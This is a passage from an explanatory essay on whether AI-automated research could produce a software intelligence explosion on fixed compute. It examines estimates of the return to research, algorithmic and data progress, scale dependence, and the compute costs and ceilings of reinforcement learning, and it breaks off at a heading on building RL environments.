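An example with made-up numbers illustrates the condition. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes the AI 1 per cent more capable, but the lab still relies heavily on people, so research effort rises by only 0.5 per cent. With a return to research of 1.5, efficiency eventually rises by another 0.75 per cent. That is less than the initial 1 per cent gain, so the process fades. If the AI did more of the work, and the same gain in capability raised research effort by 0.8 per cent, efficiency would rise by another 1.2 per cent and progress would accelerate.

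In the Jones model's fully automated lab, software that is 1 per cent more efficient provides 1 per cent more research labour. The two responses then multiply to 1, so the condition is that r, the return to research, is above 1. If they multiply to only 0.5, r has to be above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If smarter AI researchers are worth so much that the responses multiply to 1.5, an r of 0.7 would be enough.

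The condition applies to a single moment, and the responses can change as AI takes over new tasks or reaches ones it cannot do. Using recent data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1 and find that the product of all three factors is still below the threshold, though it appears to be rising.

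## What is measured software progress made of?

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research, r, at about 1 because they assume that software efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year. Newer estimates suggest that efficiency has grown much faster than that, which would raise r. But some of this growth seems to have depended on ever larger training runs. A lab with a fixed stock of chips could not keep enlarging its runs, and that limit would lower r again.

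### Two ways to measure it

Researchers measure software progress using models already released. One method tracks how much compute developers need to reach a fixed level of capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) sort models into narrow bands of capability. In each band, they find the first model with known training compute, then look for later models that used less. If at least three models qualify, they fit a line whose slope gives the yearly fall in compute. In a simple example from Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

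The other method estimates the rate of software progress by fitting an equation to data from many models. The equation relates a model's score to its training compute and release date. Suppose that models with ten times the compute score 10 points higher than others from the same year, and that models released a year later score 5 points higher than others with the same compute. A year of software progress then adds half as many points as a tenfold increase in compute, which makes it equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.2 (the square root of 10). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used this method on more than 200 language models and found that pretraining became about three times as efficient each year. Many later studies of an intelligence explosion start from that figure.

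### Why the estimates disagree

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected the main estimates, including those from two 2025 studies, one by Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. He also added his own best guess.

| Estimate | Covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
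| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, main equation | Mostly pretraining | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| The same, fixed capability | Mostly pretraining | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| The same, alternative equation | Mostly pretraining | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho, February 2026 | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

Ho's and Scher's ranges are 80 per cent intervals, and most of the others are 95 per cent intervals.

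The ranges are so wide mainly because there is little good data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach the top of any given benchmark, so researchers can compare only a few models over long periods. A trend fitted to three or four models can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would imply that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

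The statistical method uses more data but needs stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given time, which is false. If the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation cannot separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate too high or too low, and Ho accepts that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than his study found. Developers also train models to do well on benchmarks, so scores may rise faster than usefulness. Ho thinks this exaggerates progress only slightly, because the models generalise to some extent.

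Post-training is the biggest gap in these measurements. The 2024 study excludes it, and the later ones capture only part of it, because developers publish very little about how much compute they spend on it. Anthropic has informally estimated the gain from post-training at threefold a year, without giving its reasoning. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain, but this was a single jump, and nobody knows how often to expect another.

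Ho's estimate of a tenfold gain a year is therefore a judgement, and he says it might change from one day to the next. He is more confident that the true gain is severalfold a year, because quite different approaches agree on that much. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from this comparison.

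### How a faster rate changes r

To get r from yearly growth rates, we can divide the number of times efficiency doubles by the number of times research effort doubles. A threefold gain is about 1.6 doublings and a tenfold gain is about 3.3. If research effort and efficiency both triple every year, r is 1.6 ÷ 1.6 = 1. If efficiency grows tenfold instead, r is 3.3 ÷ 1.6, or about 2.1.

The comparison is fair only if both rates cover the same years. Ho thinks software progress may have sped up since post-training took off. If research effort sped up as well, r would rise by less than the speedup in software progress alone would imply.

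*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates AI's capability, the share of AI research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. In this model, an explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it can't do delay the rest. If it only becomes more capable, the lab has to spread the same compute over more tasks.

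Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their likely ranges, 49 per cent of the runs produced an explosion. That share was zero among the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent among the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

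Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. It does not ask whether software progress also needs larger training runs.

### Improvements that need larger training runs

A rate of 10 times a year is hard to reconcile with how little the models seem to have changed. GPT-2 came out in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, came out almost six years later. At that rate, training should have become about a million times more efficient in between. But both models are Transformers, and Ho doubts that the differences in their design could explain such a gain.

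Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models to find the source of the gains. They replaced the newer components of a small modern Transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the components made little difference. They also built a "retro" Transformer with older versions of four components. The separate gains from the four newer versions multiply to 3.4, but the modern Transformer was only 1.3 times as efficient as the retro one. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Testing parts separately therefore exaggerates how much each one contributes.

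They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that Transformers replaced, across a range of sizes. Researchers measure training compute in operations, the calculations that chips perform. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the Transformer's advantage by about 2.6, even though its design stayed the same.

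The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan scaling, a rule from 2020, put most extra compute into making the model bigger. Chinchilla scaling, which replaced it in 2022, increases model size and data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from published formulas instead of training new models. The two rules give similar results for runs of about 10^20 operations, but the newer rule does better in larger runs.

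Extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 operations, these results imply that training in 2025 was 21,400 times as efficient as training an LSTM. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 846 and the new scaling rule for a factor of nearly 10, or about 8,500 combined. The other changes studied together add a factor of only about 2.5. Measured in doublings, the first two changes account for 91 per cent of the progress.

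The same method gives a gain of 6,930 times from 2012 to 2023, or 2.23 times a year. The 2024 study found a gain of 22,000 times over the same period. Two discoveries and a lot of extra compute could therefore account for most of what looked like a steady stream of new algorithms.

The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers that all use the same methods but have more training compute each year. The series becomes 63 per cent more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over a slightly simpler Transformer stays at a factor of 2. A researcher who uses the LSTM as a baseline could therefore keep reporting rapid software progress even if nobody discovered anything new.

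### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations for Transformers and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the result for 10^23 is an extrapolation of five or six orders of magnitude. The largest real training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Ho says the project was short of compute, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips.

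Small changes in the measurements have large effects when extrapolated that far. In a revised version of the paper, the Transformer's advantage at the smallest scale rose from 6.3 to 7.9, but the total gain by 2023 fell from 6,930 to 3,360. When the team varied the difference between the two scaling slopes by 25 per cent, keeping the measured result at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from about 500 to 36,000. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain in every case, so that finding is much firmer than the total.

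A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap, since few researchers have tried to scale one up. Some evidence also suggests that the paper understates scale dependence. It treats mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, as a constant gain of at most 2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7x at 10^22 operations, and the other estimates 20x at 10^20.

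### How scale dependence changes r

Forethought's *Notes* also works out the efficiency gain without larger training runs. If compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have grown 155-fold from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7.

If half of the doublings in efficiency needed growing training compute, the same research effort would produce only half as many doublings on fixed compute, and r would be half as large. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) does this calculation and concludes that the problem "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion", even though the article is otherwise optimistic that an explosion would keep accelerating.

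The table combines this halving with the range of estimates for the yearly rate. It assumes that research effort triples every year.

| Measured efficiency gain per year | r if none of it needed larger runs | r if half of it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 50 times | 3.6 | 1.8 |

With Ho's best guess of 10 times a year, the faster rate and the halving almost cancel out, leaving r at about 1. Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had previously thought.

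The true share could be well above a half. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, a single discovery without which progress on fixed compute would have been far slower. However, these figures cover only pretraining and come from models that are tiny by current standards.

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how scale dependence could stop an explosion completely. Capability is usually assumed to be proportional to effective compute, so doubling efficiency doubles capability. In their extreme alternative, capability is training compute multiplied by efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller, so once efficiency exceeds compute, better algorithms don't help until compute grows. Suppose both are 100, so that capability is 100 × 100 = 10,000. If AI researchers double efficiency to 200, compute is now the smaller number, and capability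 stays at 10,000. If the lab also doubles its compute, capability rises to 200 × 200 = 40,000.

They also suggest that the past may be a poor guide because labs were scaling, which may have led them to find scale-dependent methods. A lab that expects much more compute next year has good reason to look for methods that will work well at that scale. If its supply of chips stopped growing, it would look for methods that make better use of the compute it has, and there may be many that nobody has looked for.

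Ho doubts that there are methods that would greatly improve performance with the same training compute, and asks why nobody has found them already. Weak incentives only partly explain this, because any lab would value a method that halved the cost of today's training runs, even a lab about to buy more chips. But labs have probably searched less hard than they would have if they had no other way to improve.

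Forethought's *Notes* explains how scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely. Larger training runs may make new methods worth using, as they did with the Transformer. If automated research began only after several more years of growth in chips, it might start with a large stock of unexplored methods that work only at that scale. The historical r would not measure the size of this stock.

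### How much of the progress came from data

Better data may explain much of the progress that the experiments on algorithms don't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) objects to dividing AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", because he thinks a large part of the second is better data.

Millidge's main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training set-up but performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on a larger dataset with huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions, which is much closer to what people want models to do and to what benchmarks test. He compares Qwen3 to a child coached for an exam from birth, who does far better than an equally able child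 who has never seen anything like the exam.

He also cites the Phi series, small models that kept improving without getting larger or using more compute, and the money that labs spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from big AI labs. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and he makes some exceptions. The biggest is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, though he thinks better data helped make that possible too.

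Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new datasets, with the same compute, to test directly where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a very similar experiment. The experimenters took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

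Counted in doublings, data supplied about two-thirds of the gain. The gains from data and the recipe do not simply multiply. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 made training about 15 times as efficient, well short of 12 × 3.7 = 44. That is a gain of 1.57 times a year, much slower than the 3 times a year in the 2024 study. The experimenters suggest that many of the missing gains appear only in larger models.

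These results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who trained and tested all their models on the same collection of web text. Because their experiments could not show the benefit of a better dataset, Gundlach and colleagues relied on other people's estimates of it. Ho thinks both data and scale dependence are important, but he is not sure that together they explain the rates researchers have measured.

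### Why progress through data might escape the problem

If a better dataset makes a model more capable with the same training compute, a lab with a fixed supply of chips keeps the whole benefit, so the part of r that comes from data would not need to be halved. AI systems may also be well suited to finding such improvements. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could have found many past improvements just by training models on different data and comparing the results.

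Some data improvements, however, help less as scale grows. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits a lot from the removal of low-quality text. A large model can absorb almost everything, and heavy filtering may leave it with too little to learn from. Forethought's *Notes* cites a paper which found that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. There is also a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed collection, and most of the datasets in the 2026 experiment were selected from the same web crawl.

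The shift to post-training matters because developers can make new post-training data instead of selecting it from a fixed stock. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pretraining data probably gives a one-time boost, but the supply of post-training data could grow more easily, and AI systems could help produce it. A separate problem is whether the quality of this data can keep rising once models outperform the human experts who now supply much of it.

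Training compute grew little in 2025, and Ho thinks that year's gains more likely came from better data than from scale-dependent algorithms. But progress through RL environments may itself depend on scale. A model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds, and Forethought's *Notes* reports that RL on small models stops improving at a much lower level than RL on large ones. An RL environment that is very valuable for a frontier model could therefore be almost worthless for a small one.

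## Are gains from reinforcement learning really gains from compute?

When a model improves after RL, its developer may have found a better training method or may simply have used more compute. A lab that could not get more chips would have to rely on better methods. Gains from better methods are hard to separate from gains from compute because post-training can use compute in three places that are easy to overlook: the RL run itself, the longer reasoning the model does each time someone uses it, and a larger model that produced the training data.

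A training curve, which plots a model's score against the RL compute used so far, can show whether a gain came from extra RL compute. If a new model is further along the old curve, compute explains its gain. If it scores above the old curve at the same compute, the method or the data has improved. Researchers can separate out the effect of longer reasoning by comparing two models that use the same number of tokens per answer. If a model produced the training data, they also have to count the compute used to train and run that model, which outsiders can rarely find out.

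Even the compute used in the RL run is easy to undercount. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides it into generating attempts, adjusting the model and scoring the attempts. Scoring takes almost no compute if a simple program checks the answer, but it can take a lot if another model does the grading. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that, for a model with about 8 billion weights, generating attempts took 89 per cent of the compute and adjusting the weights took 11 per cent. Halving the compute needed to run that model would have cut the compute for its RL by almost 45 per cent, so software that lets models run on less compute also reduces the compute needed for RL.

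### More training or longer reasoning?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord argues that RL makes poor use of extra compute. His main evidence is two graphs that OpenAI published when it launched o1. One plots the model's score on AIME, a difficult American maths contest for school students, against RL compute. The other plots the score against the compute o1 used to answer.

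In the two graphs, increasing inference compute about a hundredfold raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. RL therefore needed about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

OpenAI's chart for its next reasoning model, o3, fits this estimate. As RL compute grew 10,000-fold, the score on a version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 per cent. Ord also compared the finished models. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 could match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. If a 10,000-fold increase in RL is worth a 100-fold increase in inference, a tenfold increase in RL should be worth about a 3.2-fold increase in inference (the square root of 10), which is close to the roughly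 threefold saving in tokens that Ord found.

In this comparison, Ord attributes the whole difference between o1 and o3 to RL compute. If OpenAI also improved its methods between the two models, the extra compute contributed even less than he estimates, and software contributed more.

Ord's comparison of two Anthropic models separates the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a reasoning model, and Ord assumes that Anthropic trained it from the model commonly called Sonnet 3.6. He estimated how much Sonnet 3.7 would have improved on Sonnet 3.6 if it had used only as many tokens, and attributed the rest of its gain to longer reasoning.

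| Benchmark | Gain with the same number of tokens | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. At 30 times, a lab with fixed chips could run only about a thirtieth as many such tasks at once, so an AI researcher that thinks this long would have to accomplish as much as 30 that don't to justify the extra compute.

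However, the table understates what RL did. Sonnet 3.6 could not have used 30 times as many tokens well, and Ord accepts that RL taught the model to do so. This was a software improvement, but the lab needs extra compute to benefit from it every time it runs the model.

### When RL stops being cheap

RL was a good use of compute at first because developers used so little for it. The table shows how total compute changes as RL compute grows tenfold at each step, assuming pretraining takes 100 units.

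| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

Increasing RL compute tenfold, from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, raises total training compute by about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase could multiply the total by as much as 500,000.

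A lab with a fixed supply of chips would reach the limit much sooner. If it had 200 units of compute and already used half of them for RL, it could reuse an old base model and use all 200 for RL. That would only double its RL compute, which by Ord's rule would help about as much as letting the model reason 1.4 times as long.

Ord also estimates how much more RL compute it would take to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, which used to require about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier research suggests that matching it takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, RL compute would have to increase a millionfold. This figure is much less reliable than the comparison of OpenAI's graphs, because it combines two rough exchange rates, one of which is based partly on evidence from board-game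 AI.

He expected 10 or 100 times as much RL to bring another jump or two in reasoning, after which the easy gains would end. OpenAI's return to larger pretraining runs in 2026 is consistent with this, but it could also be because OpenAI had fixed its earlier problems with pretraining, which Kourabi and Patel report it had done by then.

### How much a model learns from each attempt

Ord offers a possible reason for the poor returns in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model finds out after every token what the right one was. Ord estimates that this provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of the training period. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.)

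In RL on tasks that a model either passes or fails, each attempt provides at most one bit of information. An attempt by an early reasoning model could take more than 10,000 tokens, and a long software task might take a million. Ord estimates that RL therefore gives the model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than pre-training does for the same amount of compute.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and he gives several reasons not to rely on them too much. A grader can give partial credit, which provides more information. One bit about whether a program works may be worth more than many bits about the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. He suspects that the lack of information limits breadth more than depth, so that RL makes models very good at the tasks developers choose but improves other abilities less than pretraining did.

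The argument also doesn't fully explain the graphs. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute at every stage, its curve on a logarithmic graph would move to the right but stay just as steep. The curve gets flatter only if the model learns less and less per operation as training goes on, which could happen because attempts tend to get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. That would halve the slope. Developers could then recover some of the loss by keeping attempts short.

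### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*. It agrees that much of the benefit of RL comes from longer outputs, and that extra reasoning is often the more efficient use of compute on tasks it can solve. But RL also lets models do tasks that the older model could not do with any amount of inference compute, so there is no exchange rate between RL compute and inference compute for those tasks.

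Epoch AI objects that the 10,000-fold figure rests on very little data. Ord read the slopes from a few points on graphs whose compute axes had no numbers. The missing numbers are a smaller problem than the shortage of points, because he had found another version of the o1 graphs that showed relative compute. All the training curves also come from one company, and mostly from one maths contest.

Epoch AI thinks it matters more that better methods can change the slope. In one study it cites, a newer RL recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, a common RL algorithm. Doubling the slope in OpenAI's graph would make RL about as effective as inference, although the study used much less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small expense. Epoch AI thinks the methods have probably improved considerably since then, largely through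 better and more varied tasks.

The cost of longer reasoning may not last either. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To solve about 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

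Some of that trend would disappear on fixed chips, because it includes falling hardware costs. Epoch AI adds that part of the saving comes from distillation, and that heavily distilled models do better on benchmarks than in general use. But shorter reasoning and less compute per token are software gains that a lab with fixed chips could keep. If they cut the compute needed for each task fivefold every year, they would cancel out a 30-fold increase in reasoning in just over two years.

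### Does RL have a ceiling?

OpenAI's graphs look like straight lines, but a percentage score cannot rise forever. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at a ceiling:

score − starting score = (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute spent so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. For example, a model might start at 20 per cent and have a ceiling of 60 per cent, with C_mid at 1,000 chip-hours and B at 1. It would score about 24 per cent after 100 chip-hours, 40 per cent after 1,000 and 56 per cent after 10,000. Those two tenfold increases in compute each add 16 points, but the next, to 100,000 chip-hours, adds only 3. Someone who saw only the middle of the curve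 could easily mistake it for a straight line and greatly overestimate later gains.

The study used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights trained on maths problems. In the largest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the model's scores up to 100,000.

Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling. The clearest was more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised the predicted ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. A different loss function (the formula that turns scores into adjustments to the weights) also raised it by a large margin, and so did larger batches of tasks. Longer attempts slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

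Other changes mostly helped the model reach about the same ceiling sooner. These included how the algorithm averages over attempts and rescales their scores, and a system that lets some chips keep generating attempts while others update the model. This division is not exact, however. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in their finished recipe, most versions still reached nearly the same ceiling. Even the precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model in this test, though it did help a larger one.

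A change that only makes training faster is a straightforward software gain, because the lab reaches the same score with less compute. A change that raises the maximum score is harder to quantify. If no amount of compute would take the old recipe past 52 per cent, the efficiency gain at 61 per cent is infinite. Longer attempts are a scale-dependent improvement, since they help only once the lab uses enough compute for RL. A larger model takes more compute to train and run.

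The ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of tasks. The team increased compute by repeatedly going through the same roughly 50,000 maths problems. New tasks might raise the ceiling without a larger model, but the study did not test this.

### How pretraining limits RL

If a better base model makes RL work better, some of the apparent gains from RL are really gains from pretraining compute. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where they could control all of the models' training data. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about positions, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles.

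They used a simpler, log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. This approximates the early part of the sigmoid, and they chose it because most of their runs were too short to reveal a ceiling. Even under this law, which has no ceiling, three of these equal gains take 1,000 times as much compute.

Pretraining affected both the height and the slope of the line. The better a model predicted moves in human games before RL, the higher it scored on puzzles afterwards, and at the largest amounts of RL compute the two rankings matched almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). Models pretrained on more data also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. A language model with 1 billion weights, pretrained mainly on mathematical text, showed the same pattern. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush also reports that better pretraining results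 led to better results after RL in a commercial model from Cursor, a company that makes a coding program.

Shen and colleagues then calculated how best to divide a fixed budget. The share that should go to RL rose with the budget, from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million weights to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. These models are tiny, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models. But the results imply that a lab with a fixed number of chips could gain by moving compute into RL only until it reached the best split.

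The value of RL's gains also depends on what RL changes in a model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models solved a problem on the first try with how often they solved it at least once in 1,024 tries. The most common result, especially in maths, was that RL raised the first rate and lowered the second. In these cases, the model became more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, but lost the ability to solve some others.

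In those cases RL mostly saves inference compute. If the old model needed 16 attempts to get an answer that the new one gets on the first, and a program can recognise the right answer, the lab can do the same work with about a sixteenth of the compute. That is valuable to a lab short of chips, but it doesn't extend what its AI can do.

RL sometimes did more than this. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on maths raised the success rate of Alibaba's Qwen3 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on the first try and from 34 to 51 per cent over 1,024 tries. In a sample of questions from six benchmarks, about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model might have found those methods if it had answered each question more times.

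Researchers do not yet know how far either law extrapolates. Cheng and colleagues fitted both and found that the laws' accuracy depended on the training data and the subject tested. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found a log-linear trend that could predict performance at up to 100 times the compute. The paper measured performance in Elo, the chess rating system, which has no maximum score.

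### What developers have disclosed

The few figures that developers have published on RL compute count different things.

| Model | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, early 2025 | RL used 3.75 per cent as much compute as pretraining |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | RL took place "at pretraining scale" |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, late 2025 | All post-training cost more than 10 per cent as much as pretraining |
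| Composer 2.5, 2026 | 85 per cent of all compute went into further training and RL on an existing base model |

The R1-Zero figure that Khatri and colleagues cite corresponds to 100,000 chip-hours. Chip-hours can make RL look larger than a count of operations would, because RL often leaves chips idle. The developers of Thomson 1, a model released publicly in 2026, estimated in *Thomson* (2026) that they used their chips at about 85 per cent of capacity in continued pretraining but only about 35 per cent in the first stage of RL. At those rates, an hour of RL would involve less than half as much calculation as an hour of continued pretraining on the same chips.

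The phrase about Grok 4 comes from xAI's launch post, *Grok 4* (2025). A chart in the launch video suggested that RL had used about as much compute as pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

xAI's post also allows a rough split between software and compute. It reports that better algorithms and infrastructure made training 6 times as efficient, and that the run used more than 10 times as much compute as any before it. If these are separate gains, effective compute rose at least 60-fold, or about 5.9 doublings. Software accounts for at most 2.6 of those doublings, or 44 per cent. With the same chips, xAI would have had only the sixfold gain.

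Composer 2.5, a coding model that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has by far the highest share in the table. Cursor's *Composer* page implies that the company's own training used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot's (85 ÷ 15). That training included continued pretraining on a code-heavy mix of data as well as RL. A company that starts from someone else's base model will naturally have a high ratio, so we can't infer from this one the best split for a lab that trains its own. Cursor and SpaceXAI are now training a much larger model from scratch, with 10 times as much total compute.

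### Compute hidden in the training data

As Ho warned, counting only the compute for the final run leaves out the compute used by any other model that produced the training data. For example, suppose a lab uses 100 units to train a large model, 5 to generate answers with it, and 10 to train a small model on those answers. If the small model performs as well as the large one, it appears to be ten times as efficient, although the lab used 115 units in total to produce it. The lab saves compute only in later uses, because the small model takes less compute to run and the lab can reuse the answers to train other models.

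*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's model, describes a more complicated case. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for areas such as maths, coding and following instructions, each with its own RL run. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them. To measure the compute behind the final model, one would have to count the RL runs for every expert as well as the imitation training.

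Distillation doesn't always need a larger model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor used the model as its own teacher. When the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, for instance, the training system inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point. The reminder made the model less likely to choose the wrong tool, and Cursor trained the model to behave the same way without it. This takes some extra inference compute but doesn't depend on a stronger model, so a frontier lab could use it too.

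The compute used for grading can go uncounted in the same way. Thomson 1's developers ran a grading model on 32 extra chips throughout each RL stage and reported those chips separately. If they had left them out, their RL would have appeared to use less compute than it did.

### What counts as a software gain

A post-training method is a software gain if it produces a better result with the same total compute. That total includes the base model, the attempts made during training, the weight updates, the graders and any models that produced the data. If the new model reasons for longer, the old one must get the same inference budget, for example by making 30 attempts at each task and submitting the best.

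Many published comparisons do not meet this standard. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares runs with the same number of updates in some experiments, but warns that this does not make their total compute equal. Two runs can have the same number of RL updates even if one did far more training beforehand.

*Frontier Learning* (2026) comes closer. It tests a method that trains a model on problems at the edge of its ability. After 500 steps, the model solved 72.6 per cent of hard problems, while none of the standard methods got above 5.5 per cent. The new method's run took longer, partly because harder problems led to longer reasoning, so the researchers checked whether running time or output length explained the advantage. Neither did alone. In the time the fastest standard method took to finish, the new one reached 68 per cent. Most of the gain therefore seems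 to come from a better choice of problems, which a lab could make without buying more chips.

By the same standard, the original move into RL was a software gain. When o1 appeared, a lab could have moved a few per cent of its compute from pretraining to RL and ended up with a much better reasoner with the same total compute. But once a lab has found the best split, it needs better recipes or tasks to keep improving on the same chips.

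## Can AI systems make their own training environments and data?

Once a model solves an RL task every time, it stops learning from it, so a lab needs a steady supply of new and harder tasks even if its chips stay the same. People still do much of the work of making these tasks. If AI systems took over that work, better models could make better tasks, which would train even better models. This loop could help drive an intelligence explosion, but only if the tasks keep improving along with the models.

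### How to build an RL environment

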